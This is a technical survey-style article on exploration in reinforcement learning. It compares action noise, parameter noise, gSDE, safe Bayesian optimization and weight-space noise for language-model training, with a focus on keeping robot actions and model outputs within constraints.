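# Exploring in parameter, latent or prompt space to keep learned behaviour inside constraints

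## Exploration, constraints and the places where noise can be added

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, its surroundings respond, and a number called the reward measures how well the attempt went. An algorithm then adjusts the system to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Robot controllers learn to walk and grasp this way, and language models learn to reason and write code.

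A system that learns by trial and error must sometimes try actions it would not otherwise take, and some of these may violate constraints, such as a motor's maximum command or the requirement that a robot arm not hit a person beside it. The standard way to vary actions is to add a random number to each one, which can push the action past a limit. Researchers have tried instead to add randomness to the network's weights, the internal input of a pretrained generator, the wording of an instruction, or the input to a mathematical map whose outputs all lie within the limit. How much these methods improve safety depends on the limit in question and on how often the algorithm draws new random numbers.

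### Policies, rollouts and likelihoods

The policy is the learned rule that turns what the system observes into an action. A deterministic policy returns one action. A stochastic policy returns a probability distribution, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for action $a$ in state $s$ with weights $\theta$, and the algorithm samples from it. In a robot the action might be a set of joint commands, sent many times a second. In a language model it is the next token (a word or a fragment of one) and the state is the text so far. A rollout is one complete trial, from the first observation to the last reward. Training looks for weights that maximise the expected sum of rewards over a rollout,

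$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes late rewards count for less. Often there is only one reward, at the end: 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise.

Murphy's book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes on-policy methods, which need actions that the current policy selected, from off-policy methods, which can use actions from any source, including human demonstrations. The difference matters here because exploration changes the policy that collects the data. An off-policy method can use data from a deliberately disturbed policy as it is, but an on-policy method has to account for the disturbance.

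It does so through the likelihood, which is the probability (for continuous actions, the probability density) that a policy gives to an action. Policy-gradient methods raise the log-likelihood of actions that did better than expected and lower it for the rest. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used method of this kind, also divides the action's likelihood under the policy being trained by its likelihood under the slightly older policy that collected the data. Suppose the older policy drew motor commands from a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.1, and a command of 0.9 turned out well. Moving the mean to 0.85 raises the density at 0.9 from 2.42 to 3.52, a likelihood ratio of about 1.45. PPO stops rewarding such a change once the ratio passes a set threshold, which keeps each update small. The ratio is correct only if the likelihood in the denominator is computed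 from the distribution that produced the action. *SA-VLA* (2026), a paper on training robot policies, warns that noise injected from outside the policy does not show up in PPO's ratio, so the update optimises for one distribution while the robot explores with another.

Learning needs variation. For example, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, samples several answers to one question and scores each by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct, it scores about +1.73 and the others about −0.58, so the update has a direction. If all four are wrong or all four are right, every score is zero and so is the gradient. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that this failure is hard to notice because loss curves and accuracy look stable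 while the updates do nothing.

Not all variation is useful, though. One of the simplest schemes takes the action currently estimated to be best most of the time and a random one otherwise, and Murphy notes that it can produce "dithering", in which the agent keeps switching between courses of action. Jiang, Marangola and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prompt Driven Exploration* that adding noise to individual actions yields rollouts close to the ones the policy already favours and usually leaves the overall strategy intact. A robot that reaches for the wrong object will then keep reaching for it along slightly different paths and receive no reward.

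### Four meanings of "constraint"

Papers about safe exploration use "constraint" for at least four different things, so a result about one is easy to misread as a result about another.

Engineers who work on actuators usually use "constraint" to mean that in each state $s$ the policy may select only from a set of allowed actions, the feasible set. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2025) defines its whole problem this way. A maximum drug dose per step, an example from *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), is such a constraint. These constraints are convenient because a program can check an action before it is executed.

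A minimum distance between a robot and a person is a harder constraint, because it defines a set of states that the system must never reach, and the state depends on everything the robot did earlier and on how the world responded. Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, explain that checking one step at a time is not enough, because a robot can be in a state that passes every local test and still take a later action that ends in failure. Their monitor therefore estimates the lowest safety score along the rest of the trajectory. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect seven ways to formulate safety constraints. Some cap the expected number of visits to unsafe states, one caps the probability of any visit at all, and the strictest require the limit to hold at every step with probability one.

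People who start from a policy trained on demonstrations often use "constraint" in a statistical sense. They want exploration to stay within the support of the demonstrations, the region of actions that the demonstrator might plausibly have taken. This is sensible, since human operators seldom damage the equipment, but its value depends on the quality of the demonstrations. *DexDICE* (2026) starts from two sets of demonstrations: one earns high returns but may violate safety constraints that nobody has written down, and the other is safe but mediocre. A policy that stayed within the support of the high-scoring set could be unsafe throughout. Safe demonstrations don't guarantee a safe policy either, because Ahmed and Begum observe that imitation policies often fail even inside their training distribution, as small errors compound.

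For language models, "constraint" commonly refers to coherence. Reinforcement learning can push a model so far from its starting point that it writes nonsense. The usual remedy is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new output distribution is from the old. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, trained a small Llama model on dialogue and on coding problems with and without that penalty. Without it, reward rose for a while and then collapsed as the divergence shot up. With it, training stayed stable but reward levelled off early. Such a penalty keeps the text readable but doesn't ensure that it is permitted, since the original model may have been capable of fluent but forbidden answers.

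Robot experiments show how much these meanings differ, because a policy can stay close to its demonstrations and still break a constraint added later. Chen, Ruan and Kingston (2026), in *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization*, took policies that perform well on their original tasks, with success rates of 98% to 100% on two of the three simulated benchmarks, and added constraints such as a moving obstacle. Without modification, the policies broke the new constraints in 76% to 100% of episodes. Most of them could not observe the obstacle, but even when it was made visible to the general-purpose robot policies on one benchmark, they still broke the constraints in 86% and 92% of episodes.

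Even when a plan meets the constraint imposed on it, the robot can violate a state constraint or leave the demonstrations' support. Chen and colleagues also tested projection, which shifts the policy's planned motion to the nearest one that avoids the obstacle. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, every projected waypoint was free of collisions, yet the robot collided in 24% to 28% of episodes, because the plans ran along the edge of the forbidden region and the controller could not follow them exactly. In one episode on another benchmark, projection avoided the obstacle but left the arm in a position unlike anything in its training data, where it wavered until time ran out.

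### Where the randomness can enter

By default the randomness goes on the action. If $\mu(s_t;\theta)$ is the action a deterministic policy would take, the system executes

$$a_t = \mu(s_t;\theta) + \epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),$$

with a fresh $\epsilon_t$ at every step. Sampling each token of an answer separately is the language-model counterpart. Action noise guarantees no limit at all, because a normal distribution has no largest value, although it does keep the likelihood easy to compute.

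Parameter noise adds the random term to the policy's parameters, $a_t = \mu(s_t;\theta+\epsilon)$, and the algorithm draws $\epsilon$ once, before the rollout begins. *Exploration in Continuous Control RL* (Raffin, 2026) illustrates this with a textbook motor controller with two weights, one multiplying the current error and the other multiplying the error's rate of change. Perturbing those weights makes the controller slightly stiffer or slacker for the whole rollout, whereas action noise would make it twitchy. *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues, 2017) showed that, with parameter noise, a deterministic policy always produces the same action for the same state within a rollout. The paper also adapts the scale of the noise to the change it causes in the actions.

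Some policies already take a random input. A diffusion policy turns a vector of random numbers, called the latent, into an action by removing noise in stages. In *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) freeze that network and train a small second policy to choose the latent. Exploring this way could keep actions close to the demonstrations, but Wagenmaker and colleagues state that the match with the demonstrator's actions is assured only for latents drawn from the standard normal distribution.

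When a policy takes instructions in ordinary language, it can explore through changes in their wording. Jiang and colleagues sample a prompt, keep it fixed for a rollout, and judge the result by the original task. With the weights unchanged, the policy can explore only what it can already do under some instruction, but this does not bound any single action.

Finally, noise from any of these sources can pass through a map before it reaches the motor. In state $s$, the policy proposes a raw action $u$, and the system executes $g(s,u)$, where $g$ outputs only feasible actions. Every executed action is then feasible from the first step of training, provided that someone can specify the feasible set correctly for every state. Clipping is the simplest such map, and Stolz and colleagues discuss several others.

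### A motor with a limit

Suppose a motor accepts commands up to 1.0, and the policy's mean command is 0.8 at every step of a 100-step rollout. The noise is normal with standard deviation 0.1. The limit is then two standard deviations above the mean, so the command at any given step exceeds it with probability 0.0228.

With fresh noise at each step, 2.3% of steps break the limit. The chance that a 100-step rollout has no violations is $0.9772^{100}$, about 10%, so about 90% of rollouts contain at least one. If the algorithm instead draws the offset once and keeps it for the whole rollout, only 2.3% of rollouts break the limit, but those break it at all 100 steps. This is the simplest form of parameter noise, in which the policy has a single weight of 0.8 that is perturbed before each trial. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Raffin, Kober and Stulp, 2020) describes an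 intermediate option, redrawing the noise parameters every few steps, and the table includes a redraw every ten steps. In the table's last row, each command is clipped to 1.0 before it is sent.

| How the noise reaches the motor | Rollouts with a violation | Average steps over the limit in such a rollout | Expected violations per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh at every step | 90% | 2.5 | 2.3 |
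| Redrawn every 10 steps | 21% | 11 | 2.3 |
| Drawn once per rollout | 2.3% | 100 | 2.3 |
| Any of these, then clipped to 1.0 | 0% | – | 0 |

The expected number of violations is the same in the first three rows because expectations add across steps whether or not the steps are correlated. Correlation only changes how the violations cluster. Wachi and colleagues state, for visits to unsafe states, that the probability of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number. This bound can be very loose. In the motor example, an expected 2.3 violations is compatible with either a 90% or a 2.3% chance of at least one violation.

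So whether each scheme passes depends on what the rule limits. If the rule allows an average of 2.5 violations per rollout, all four rows pass. If it allows a 5% chance of any violation in a rollout, fresh noise fails badly and the single draw passes. If the limit must hold at every step, only clipping passes. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction for humanoid and aerial robots, between capping the expected cumulative cost and keeping the whole trajectory safe with a given probability.

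Violations also bunch within episodes in robot tests. In Chen and colleagues' simulated obstacle tests, projection and one setting of a rival method that steers the policy with gradients each had violations in 14% of 50 episodes. But projection averaged 1.68 violating steps per episode and the gradient method 6.78, or about 12 and 48 steps per episode with violations. Anyone judging a claim of safe exploration should therefore check both the share of episodes with violations and the average number of violating steps.

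Holding noise steady does have the benefit of making movement smoother. Raffin and colleagues tried fresh noise on a robot neck moved by four tendons. The software kept the tendon forces between 10 and 40 newtons but didn't limit how quickly they changed. The rapid jitter was wearing the tendons against their bearings and would have snapped them, so the researchers stopped the run early. With their smoother noise, training on the same robot ran for two hours.

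But smoothness and consistency do not keep a command under 1.0. Over 100 rollouts, the chance that the motor with a held offset breaks its limit at least once is back at 90%, and each violation lasts for the entire rollout. That is the worse outcome for a motor that tolerates brief overloads but burns out under long ones. OpenAI's *Better exploration with parameter noise* (2017) describes an extreme form of this consistency in early trials, where the perturbation was sometimes so strong that the agent repeated the same action over and over. Halving the standard deviation to 0.05 would do more for this motor than holding the noise fixed. Even with fresh noise at every step, only about 0.3% of rollouts would then contain a violation, though the motor would explore only half as far. Because some violations would remain, the motor still needs the map to satisfy a hard constraint.

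## Perturbing the weights of a control policy

The motor with a limit had a single weight, so it was easy to see how a perturbation of 0.1 would change its command. A neural network has thousands of weights, and the same perturbation can barely change one network's actions but make another network useless. Rückstieß and colleagues perturbed the weights of small policies in 2008. Plappert and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks in 2017, largely by setting the size of the noise according to its effect on the actions.

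### One perturbed policy per rollout

Their procedure runs as follows.

1. Put layer normalization between the layers that will receive noise. It rescales the signals inside a layer to a common mean and spread, so that one noise scale suits every layer even though some layers are more sensitive than others.
2. Before each rollout, draw a perturbed copy of the weights, $\tilde\theta = \theta + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$, and keep it fixed until the rollout ends.
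3. Let the perturbed policy act, and store what happens.
4. Train the clean weights $\theta$ on the stored data and throw the perturbation away.

The last step needs an off-policy algorithm. On-policy algorithms can use parameter noise too, but with a gradient that accounts for the weights drawn.

For Atari games, Plappert and colleagues used DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each possible action and picks the highest. They gave the network an extra output that imitates this choice, and perturbed only the fully connected layers leading to that output, not the layers that process the image. Even this original version of parameter noise included a little action noise, a random move 1% of the time, because a perturbed policy can get stuck.

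### Setting the scale through the actions

A suitable $\sigma$ depends on the network and drifts as training goes on. The algorithm therefore measures how far apart the clean policy $\pi$ and the perturbed policy $\tilde\pi$ are in their actions, and corrects $\sigma$ at regular intervals:

$$\sigma_{k+1} = \begin{cases} 1.01\,\sigma_k & \text{if } d(\pi,\tilde\pi) \le \delta \\ \sigma_k / 1.01 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

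For continuous actions with $N$ components, the distance is a root mean square over the components and over a batch of stored states:

$$d(\pi,\tilde\pi) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_s\big[(\pi(s)_i - \tilde\pi(s)_i)^2\big]}.$$

If $\tilde\pi$ were $\pi$ plus independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.2, each squared difference would average 0.04, and $d$ would be 0.2. Setting $\delta = 0.2$ therefore gives parameter noise the same typical effect on the actions as ordinary action noise of 0.2, so the two can be compared fairly. If a robot has two joints and the perturbation shifts one by 0.3 and the other by 0.1 (both root mean squares), then $d = \sqrt{(0.09+0.01)/2} \approx 0.22$. This is over the threshold, so the algorithm shrinks $\sigma$ by 1%. With adjustments of this size, doubling $\sigma$ takes 70 consecutive increases.

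Games need a different distance, because adding the same constant to every action's value changes the values but not which action is chosen. Plappert and colleagues turn the values into probabilities and use the KL divergence. The threshold is the divergence between a policy that always takes the best action and one that takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$, which is $-\log(1-\epsilon+\epsilon/|A|)$ for $|A|$ actions. With 18 actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it is about 0.099.

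### Results on games and simulated robots

Plappert and colleagues trained agents on 21 Atari games for 40 million frames each, with three random seeds per game. In their learning curves, agents with parameter noise often score higher than agents that explore with random moves, and usually improve sooner, especially in games such as Enduro that need consistent behaviour. But those scores were measured with the exploration noise still on. When it is turned off for the final evaluation, agents trained with parameter noise have a higher median score in 8 games, a lower one in 11 and an equal one in 2. Some of the gains are large (1,310 against 250 in Frostbite) and many of the losses are small (390.5 against 406 in Breakout). With only three seeds, it is safest to conclude that parameter noise helps a great deal in a few games and makes little difference in many.

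Agents using either kind of noise scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must make a long sequence of correct moves before scoring any points. A perturbed policy acts consistently, but nothing guides it towards the right sequence.

The same paper compared parameter noise with evolution strategies, which also perturb the weights but learn only from each rollout's total score. DQN with parameter noise did at least as well as evolution strategies in 15 of the 21 games, using one twenty-fifth of the data. That advantage comes from step 4, where the algorithm learns from every timestep of every rollout.

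Among the simulated robots, parameter noise helped most clearly on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. With action noise, correlated or not, the agent learned to flip onto its back and wriggle forward, and it kept doing that. With parameter noise, it started the same way but then found a better behaviour. On the other tasks with frequent rewards, parameter noise performed about as well as the alternatives, but so did no noise at all, so these tasks are a weak test of exploration. The differences were sharper when rewards came only after real progress. Only parameter noise produced a successful policy for swinging up a pole or driving a car out of a valley. On a sparse-reward version of HalfCheetah, the agent with parameter noise reached the reward but didn't learn from it, and on a harder swimming task every variant failed.

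A toy problem shows why consistency helps. An agent starts near the left end of a chain of $N$ states and can step left or right. The reward is 0.001 at the left end and 1 at the right end. Separate random steps mostly cancel out, so the agent finds the small reward and seldom the large one, whereas a perturbed policy may choose "right" in every state and go straight to the large reward. Parameter noise solved longer chains than random moves did. Plappert and colleagues point out that this test favours the method, since the best action is the same in every state. They expect parameter noise to do less well when the best action differs between states.

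### Perturbing only the last layer

Holding one perturbation for a whole rollout limits how much a long rollout can explore, and perturbing every weight gets harder as networks grow. Raffin and colleagues addressed both problems in 2020 with generalized state-dependent exploration, or gSDE. Let $z(s)$ be the features in the policy's last hidden layer, so that the clean action is $\mu(s) = \theta_\mu z(s)$. The robot executes

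$$a = \theta_\mu z(s) + \theta_\epsilon z(s) = (\theta_\mu + \theta_\epsilon)\, z(s), \qquad \theta_\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),$$

and the algorithm redraws $\theta_\epsilon$ every $n$ steps. This is parameter noise confined to the last layer. Between redraws the noise is a fixed function of the state, so similar states receive similar offsets and the motion stays smooth. In any one state the offset to action $j$ is normal with standard deviation $\sqrt{\sum_i (\sigma_{ij} z_i)^2}$, so its density is easy to compute. The formula also means that the noise grows with the features: a state that doubles them doubles the spread of the actions.

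Raffin and colleagues tested the method on four simulated walking tasks with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a common off-policy algorithm. They ran each setting ten times, for a million steps per run. They measured jerkiness with a continuity cost, which is 0 if the action never changes and 100 if it jumps from one limit to the other at every step. Each cell of the table gives the mean return, then the continuity cost during training.

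| Noise | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 2562 / 2.6 | 2600 / 2.0 | 1661 / 1.8 | 2216 / 1.8 |
| Fresh action noise | 2994 / 4.8 | 3394 / 5.1 | 2434 / 3.6 | 2225 / 3.6 |
| Parameter noise, all layers | 2834 / 2.9 | 3294 / 2.1 | 1685 / 2.2 | 2294 / 1.8 |
| gSDE, redrawn every 8 steps | 2850 / 4.1 | 3459 / 3.9 | 2646 / 2.4 | 2341 / 2.5 |
| gSDE, redrawn every 64 steps | 2970 / 3.5 | 3160 / 3.5 | 2476 / 2.0 | 2324 / 2.3 |
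| gSDE, once per rollout | 2741 / 3.1 | 3044 / 2.6 | 2503 / 1.8 | 2267 / 2.2 |

Full parameter noise cut jerkiness by 39% to 59% compared with fresh action noise and kept most of the return on three tasks. On Hopper, it did barely better than no added noise. Redrawing gSDE's noise every 8 steps gave the best mean return on three of the four tasks. It caused less jerkiness than fresh noise but usually more than full parameter noise. The interval $n$ between redraws is therefore the setting to adjust when a robot shakes too much or explores too little.

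The policy trained with gSDE had an average error of 2.65 mm and 2.85° on the tendon-driven neck that fresh noise had nearly wrecked. A controller built from a physical model of the neck had an error of 1.32 mm and 2.90°. A policy trained instead with a low-pass filter on the commands was similarly accurate but had about twice the jitter. Raffin and colleagues also taught a four-legged robot to walk in about eight hours of interaction, and a model car to drive around a track in under half an hour. These tests relied on separate safeguards. Software clipped the neck's tendon forces, an external system tracked the walking robot, and a safety driver stopped the car when it was about to crash.

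### Newer comparisons

By 2026 coloured noise, which is action noise whose successive values are correlated, had become a strong alternative to gSDE. White noise is uncorrelated, and pink and red noise are increasingly smooth. López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to... Red?*, compared gSDE with 49 schedules of coloured noise on four simulated manipulation tasks, in 6,000 training runs. Averaged over the tasks, gSDE reduced jerk to 0.44 of its level under white noise but led to the least efficient learning of all 50 strategies. Red noise reduced jerk to 0.32 of that level and led to somewhat faster learning than white noise, mostly because of gains on one easy reaching task.

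This is weaker evidence against gSDE than it seems, because López and Cruz redrew its noise only once per rollout. In the table above, that setting returned less than redrawing every 8 steps on all four tasks. Their experiment doesn't show how gSDE with frequent redraws would compare. An earlier test in *Colored Noise in PPO* (2023) is consistent with the idea that default gSDE may hold its noise too long. Default gSDE performed like strongly correlated noise, which did poorly there on some tasks. For example, with a single environment, a four-legged robot in a set of rooms averaged a return of 7.5 under red noise and 11.4 under white noise.

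In a June 2026 workshop talk, Raffin said that exploring in parameter space produces smooth motion and works well under sparse rewards, but "does not scale easily". Raffin also listed not using immediate rewards as a drawback. This applies to black-box methods that score whole rollouts, but Plappert and colleagues' version does use immediate rewards. The objection about scale is stronger. Karino, Tanaka and colleagues (2018) had already argued in *Switching Isotropic and Directional Exploration with Parameter Space Noise* that equal noise on every weight can be inefficient in a large network, because it doesn't favour directions that have worked well.

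### Recognising too much or too little noise

$\sigma$ alone does not show how much the policy explores, so it helps to log $d$, the most direct measure, and the largest single deviation in the batch, which the root mean square can hide. If $\sigma$ keeps rising while $d$ stays under its threshold, the actions may already be at their limits, where more noise in the weights does not change them.

Comparing the returns of perturbed and clean policies also helps in judging the noise scale. The noise is too strong if the perturbed policies fail almost at once, or repeat one action whatever the state, while the clean policy does not. It is too weak if different draws give nearly the same rollouts and $d$ is close to zero.

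Karino and colleagues show how exploration noise can shrink without being noticed. They adjusted the shape of the noise to favour perturbations that had earned high returns. If the reward is sparse and every return is zero, all perturbations get equal weight, so the next distribution copies the spread of the last few draws. Small draws are more common than large ones, and over many updates the spread shrinks towards zero. As a result, in a problem with only two parameters, 36 of 100 runs never left their starting point and only 44 found the optimum. When they mixed in noise of a fixed size whenever the returns were alike, all 100 runs succeeded. Under sparse rewards, a string of identical returns can therefore mean either weak noise or a hard task, and one has to look at $d$ or at the states visited to tell which.

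Jerk is mostly useful for choosing how often to redraw the noise. A robot that shakes may need noise that lasts longer, while one that drifts in a single direction for the whole rollout may need more frequent redraws. Training once with no added noise is also useful, because if that works equally well, you can't use the task to tell good exploration from bad.

### An average deviation is not a limit

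The adaptive rule controls an average over states and action components, so it can permit extreme changes in a few states. For example, if an action ranges from −1 to 1 and the perturbed policy matches the clean one in 99 of 100 states but chooses the opposite limit in the last, then $d = \sqrt{2^2/100} = 0.2$, which is equal to the threshold. The batch also comes from past rollouts, so it may lack the states the perturbed policy is about to visit. The rule also makes its correction only after the perturbed policy has started acting.

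Smoothness can work against a constraint on the states. López and Cruz drove a simulated arm with noise alone for 50 steps at a time. The gripper's maximum distance from its start averaged 24.5 cm with white noise and 61.4 cm with red noise, although both kinds have the same distribution at any single step. This greater reach makes correlated noise good at finding distant rewards, but it also carries the gripper further towards anything it should not touch. A perturbation of the weights that lasts for a whole rollout poses the same risk. Parameter noise therefore suits limits on wear and vibration, but stricter constraints need an additional mechanism.

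### Limits on the expected cost

One such mechanism puts the constraint into the objective. In *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) present C-PGPE, an algorithm that learns the distribution from which it draws the policy's weights. Each rollout has a cost $C$ as well as a reward, and the expected cost, averaged over both weights and rollouts, must not exceed a limit $b$. C-PGPE shifts the distribution to increase the expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the expected cost, raises $\lambda$ when the expected cost exceeds $b$, lowers it otherwise, and repeats.

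Under their assumptions, the final distribution comes as close as desired to the best one that respects the budget, and a slightly tighter budget removes the remaining violation. The assumptions are demanding. The main ones are that the objective has no poor local optima and that cost and reward change smoothly with the weights. The result also gives no such guarantee for the policies tried during the search. Even for the final distribution, it limits only an average, and in the motor example the same average was compatible with very different chances of a violation.

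Expected cost can also change when the noise is turned off and the clean policy takes over. Montenegro and colleagues bound this change by $L\sigma\sqrt{d_\Theta}$, where $d_\Theta$ is the number of weights and $L$ measures how sensitive the cost is to them. The corresponding bound for action noise has the number of action components in place of $d_\Theta$, but its constant grows with the length of the rollout. Plappert and colleagues' HalfCheetah policy had about 5,700 weights and 6 action components, so the square roots are roughly 75 and 2.4. The comparison therefore shifts towards parameter noise as policies get smaller and rollouts get longer.

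The method in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives stronger protection during training. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability the violation stays below the sum of a fixed estimation bias and a sampling error throughout training. If the first policy is unsafe, the violation decays to the same level. The sampling error vanishes as the number of rollouts per update grows, but extra rollouts are hard to collect on a physical robot.

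### Safe search over controller gains

When a controller has only a few parameters, an algorithm can check each candidate before trying it. SafeOpt is the best-known method of this kind. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used it to tune two gains of a small four-rotor drone. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns a prediction and its uncertainty, estimates the score $J(a)$ of any gains $a$ from the flights so far. With predicted mean $\mu(a)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(a)$, the algorithm counts gains as safe only if

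$$\mu(a) - \beta\,\sigma(a) \ge J_{\min},$$

where $J_{\min}$ is the lowest acceptable score and $\beta$ sets the caution. Among the safe gains, it considers those that might be the best and those whose result might prove further gains safe, and tries whichever is most uncertain.

The search began from poor but stable gains and covered a grid of 10,000 combinations, including some certain to cause a crash. In 30 flights it found a fast, smooth controller without testing any gains that performed below the threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimization, which tests whichever gains are expected to be most informative, would have started with an unstable controller.

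"Safe" here meant that a whole flight achieved a minimum score. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to safety functions separate from the score, such as limits on states or inputs. For the motor, the safety function could be the gap between 1.0 and the highest command in a trial. A trial would then be safe if no command exceeded 1.0. This condition is much stricter than a limit on average deviation, but it would still hold only with high probability.

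That probability depends on assumptions that Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, consider unrealistic. In theory, $\beta$ should change with the data, but implementations usually set it to 2 or another constant, as the drone experiment did, and this voids the guarantee. Calculating the correct $\beta$ requires an upper bound on the norm of the unknown score function, which is roughly a measure of how irregular the function is, and they know of no way to derive this bound from ordinary engineering knowledge. Experiments in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) show that too low a bound leads to violations, while too high a bound can leave the algorithm with no new gains it may try.

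Fiedler and colleagues propose using a Lipschitz constant instead, a cap $L$ on how fast the score can change as the gains change, together with a cap $E$ on the measurement error. If gains $a$ scored $y$, then gains $a'$ are safe whenever $y - E - L\lVert a - a'\rVert \ge J_{\min}$. With a score of 10, an error of at most 1, a threshold of 5 and $L = 20$, every setting within 0.2 of $a$ is safe. Engineers can sometimes get $L$ from physics or a good simulator, and if both caps are right, the guarantee is certain rather than probabilistic. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) applies the approach to vehicle controllers with several constraints. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) keeps the norm but presents an algorithm that learns a deliberately high estimate of it from data, with statistical guarantees. The paper uses this algorithm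 to tune a real rotating pendulum.

All these methods need a safe controller to start from, and most work only with few parameters. At the drone's resolution of 100 values per gain, six gains would already give a trillion combinations. Wang (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, handles more gains by modelling the score as a sum of functions that each involve only a few of them. This method tuned several coupled controllers of a real electric motor without breaking its hard signal limit. A neural policy with thousands of weights still has far too many parameters for these methods. In its simulated tests, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* therefore keeps the weights of a trained SAC policy fixed and searches only over a bias added to the policy.

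## Perturbing the weights of a language model

Safe search over controller gains works for only a handful of parameters, whereas a language model has billions. Still, in 2025 and 2026 several groups trained language models by adding random noise to their weights. The noise typically had a standard deviation of a few thousandths or less per weight. The models had between 0.5 and 8 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading systems. The researchers mostly wanted to improve answers in mathematics and code without making the models produce nonsense.

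### Temperature and the order of tokens

At each position in an answer, a language model gives every token $i$ a score $z_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The model then draws one token at random, and makes a new draw at the next position. This randomness is action noise, and the temperature $T$ sets its strength. Raising $T$ brings the probabilities closer together but cannot change their order, because $p_i/p_j = e^{(z_i-z_j)/T}$ is above 1 whenever $z_i$ is larger than $z_j$. For example, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% at $T=1$, and 51%, 31% and 19% at $T=2$.

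Noise in the weights changes the scores themselves. If it moved them to 1.4, 1.6 and 0, the second token would become the most likely. The same altered weights also produce the rest of the answer, so the model may take a different approach throughout. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) gives this as a main reason to explore in weight space. Token sampling can still produce any answer, but it will almost never produce the whole of an approach that has a low probability at every step.

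A higher temperature also makes senseless tokens more likely. Suppose that each token has a 0.1% chance of derailing the argument. A 2,000-token answer then has a 14% chance of containing no such token. If a higher temperature doubles the risk per token, that chance falls to 2%. Models recover from some slips, so this overstates the damage, but training runs show the same tendency. In *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model at temperatures from 1.0 to 1.7. Results worsened above 1.5 and collapsed at 1.7.

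### One perturbed model per batch

Bai and colleagues add parameter noise to GRPO and call the result PSN-GRPO. Before each batch, the algorithm adds Gaussian noise to the weights. The perturbed model answers 512 questions eight times each, a program checks the final answers, and GRPO scores them as usual. The algorithm then discards the noise and updates the clean weights, with an importance-sampling correction for the mismatch between the two models. The noise changes the model's behaviour from one batch to the next, but all eight answers to a question come from the same perturbed model, so the differences within a group still come from token sampling.

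The noise worked best when added to the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process each position separately. Perturbing whole layers or only the output layer gave smaller gains when the model had 128 or more attempts at a problem.

Bai and colleagues tested two ways to set the scale $\sigma$. The first is the adaptive rule from the previous section, with a target KL divergence of 0.03 between the clean and perturbed models. This rule corrects $\sigma$ only after each batch, so noise suited to a batch of hard questions may be applied to a batch of easy ones.

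The second scheduler adjusts $\sigma$ before the batch. The clean model writes two trial answers to each question, and the scheduler calculates how similar they are in meaning and how confident the model was. Confidence is the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the model's distribution, rescaled to between 0 and 1. If similarity plus confidence is at or above its historical average, $\sigma$ rises by 1%; otherwise it falls by about 1%. The reasoning is that a model needs more exploration when it confidently gives similar answers.

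Generating answers takes at least 70% of training time, so adding two trial answers to the existing eight should slow training by about 17%. Measured throughput fell by about 8%, relative to PSN-GRPO with a fixed noise scale rather than plain GRPO. Bai and colleagues attribute the smaller slowdown to the trial answers running on processors that would otherwise have sat idle while the longest answers finished.

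This scheduler never compares the perturbed model with the clean one, so it does not control how far the noise moves the model's behaviour. This is a weakness when the behaviour must stay inside constraints. The only cap is on $\sigma$, which must stay within 20% of its starting value, so the starting value is the important choice.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, averaged over five benchmarks. Each figure is pass@$k$, the percentage chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct, estimated from 300 answers per problem.

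| Training method | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.7 | 48.7 | 74.7 |
| PSN-GRPO, fixed noise | 43.6 | 50.0 | 77.1 |
| PSN-GRPO, first scheduler | 42.5 | 48.7 | 75.1 |
| PSN-GRPO, second scheduler | 44.1 | 50.6 | 79.5 |

The first scheduler did about as well as plain GRPO and worse than keeping the noise fixed. The second did best, with most of its advantage at 256 attempts. Its largest gain was on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, where it raised the score with 256 attempts from 72.6% to 81.7%, or by about three problems. With two attempts, it scored 28.1% on the same set, below GRPO's 30.9%.

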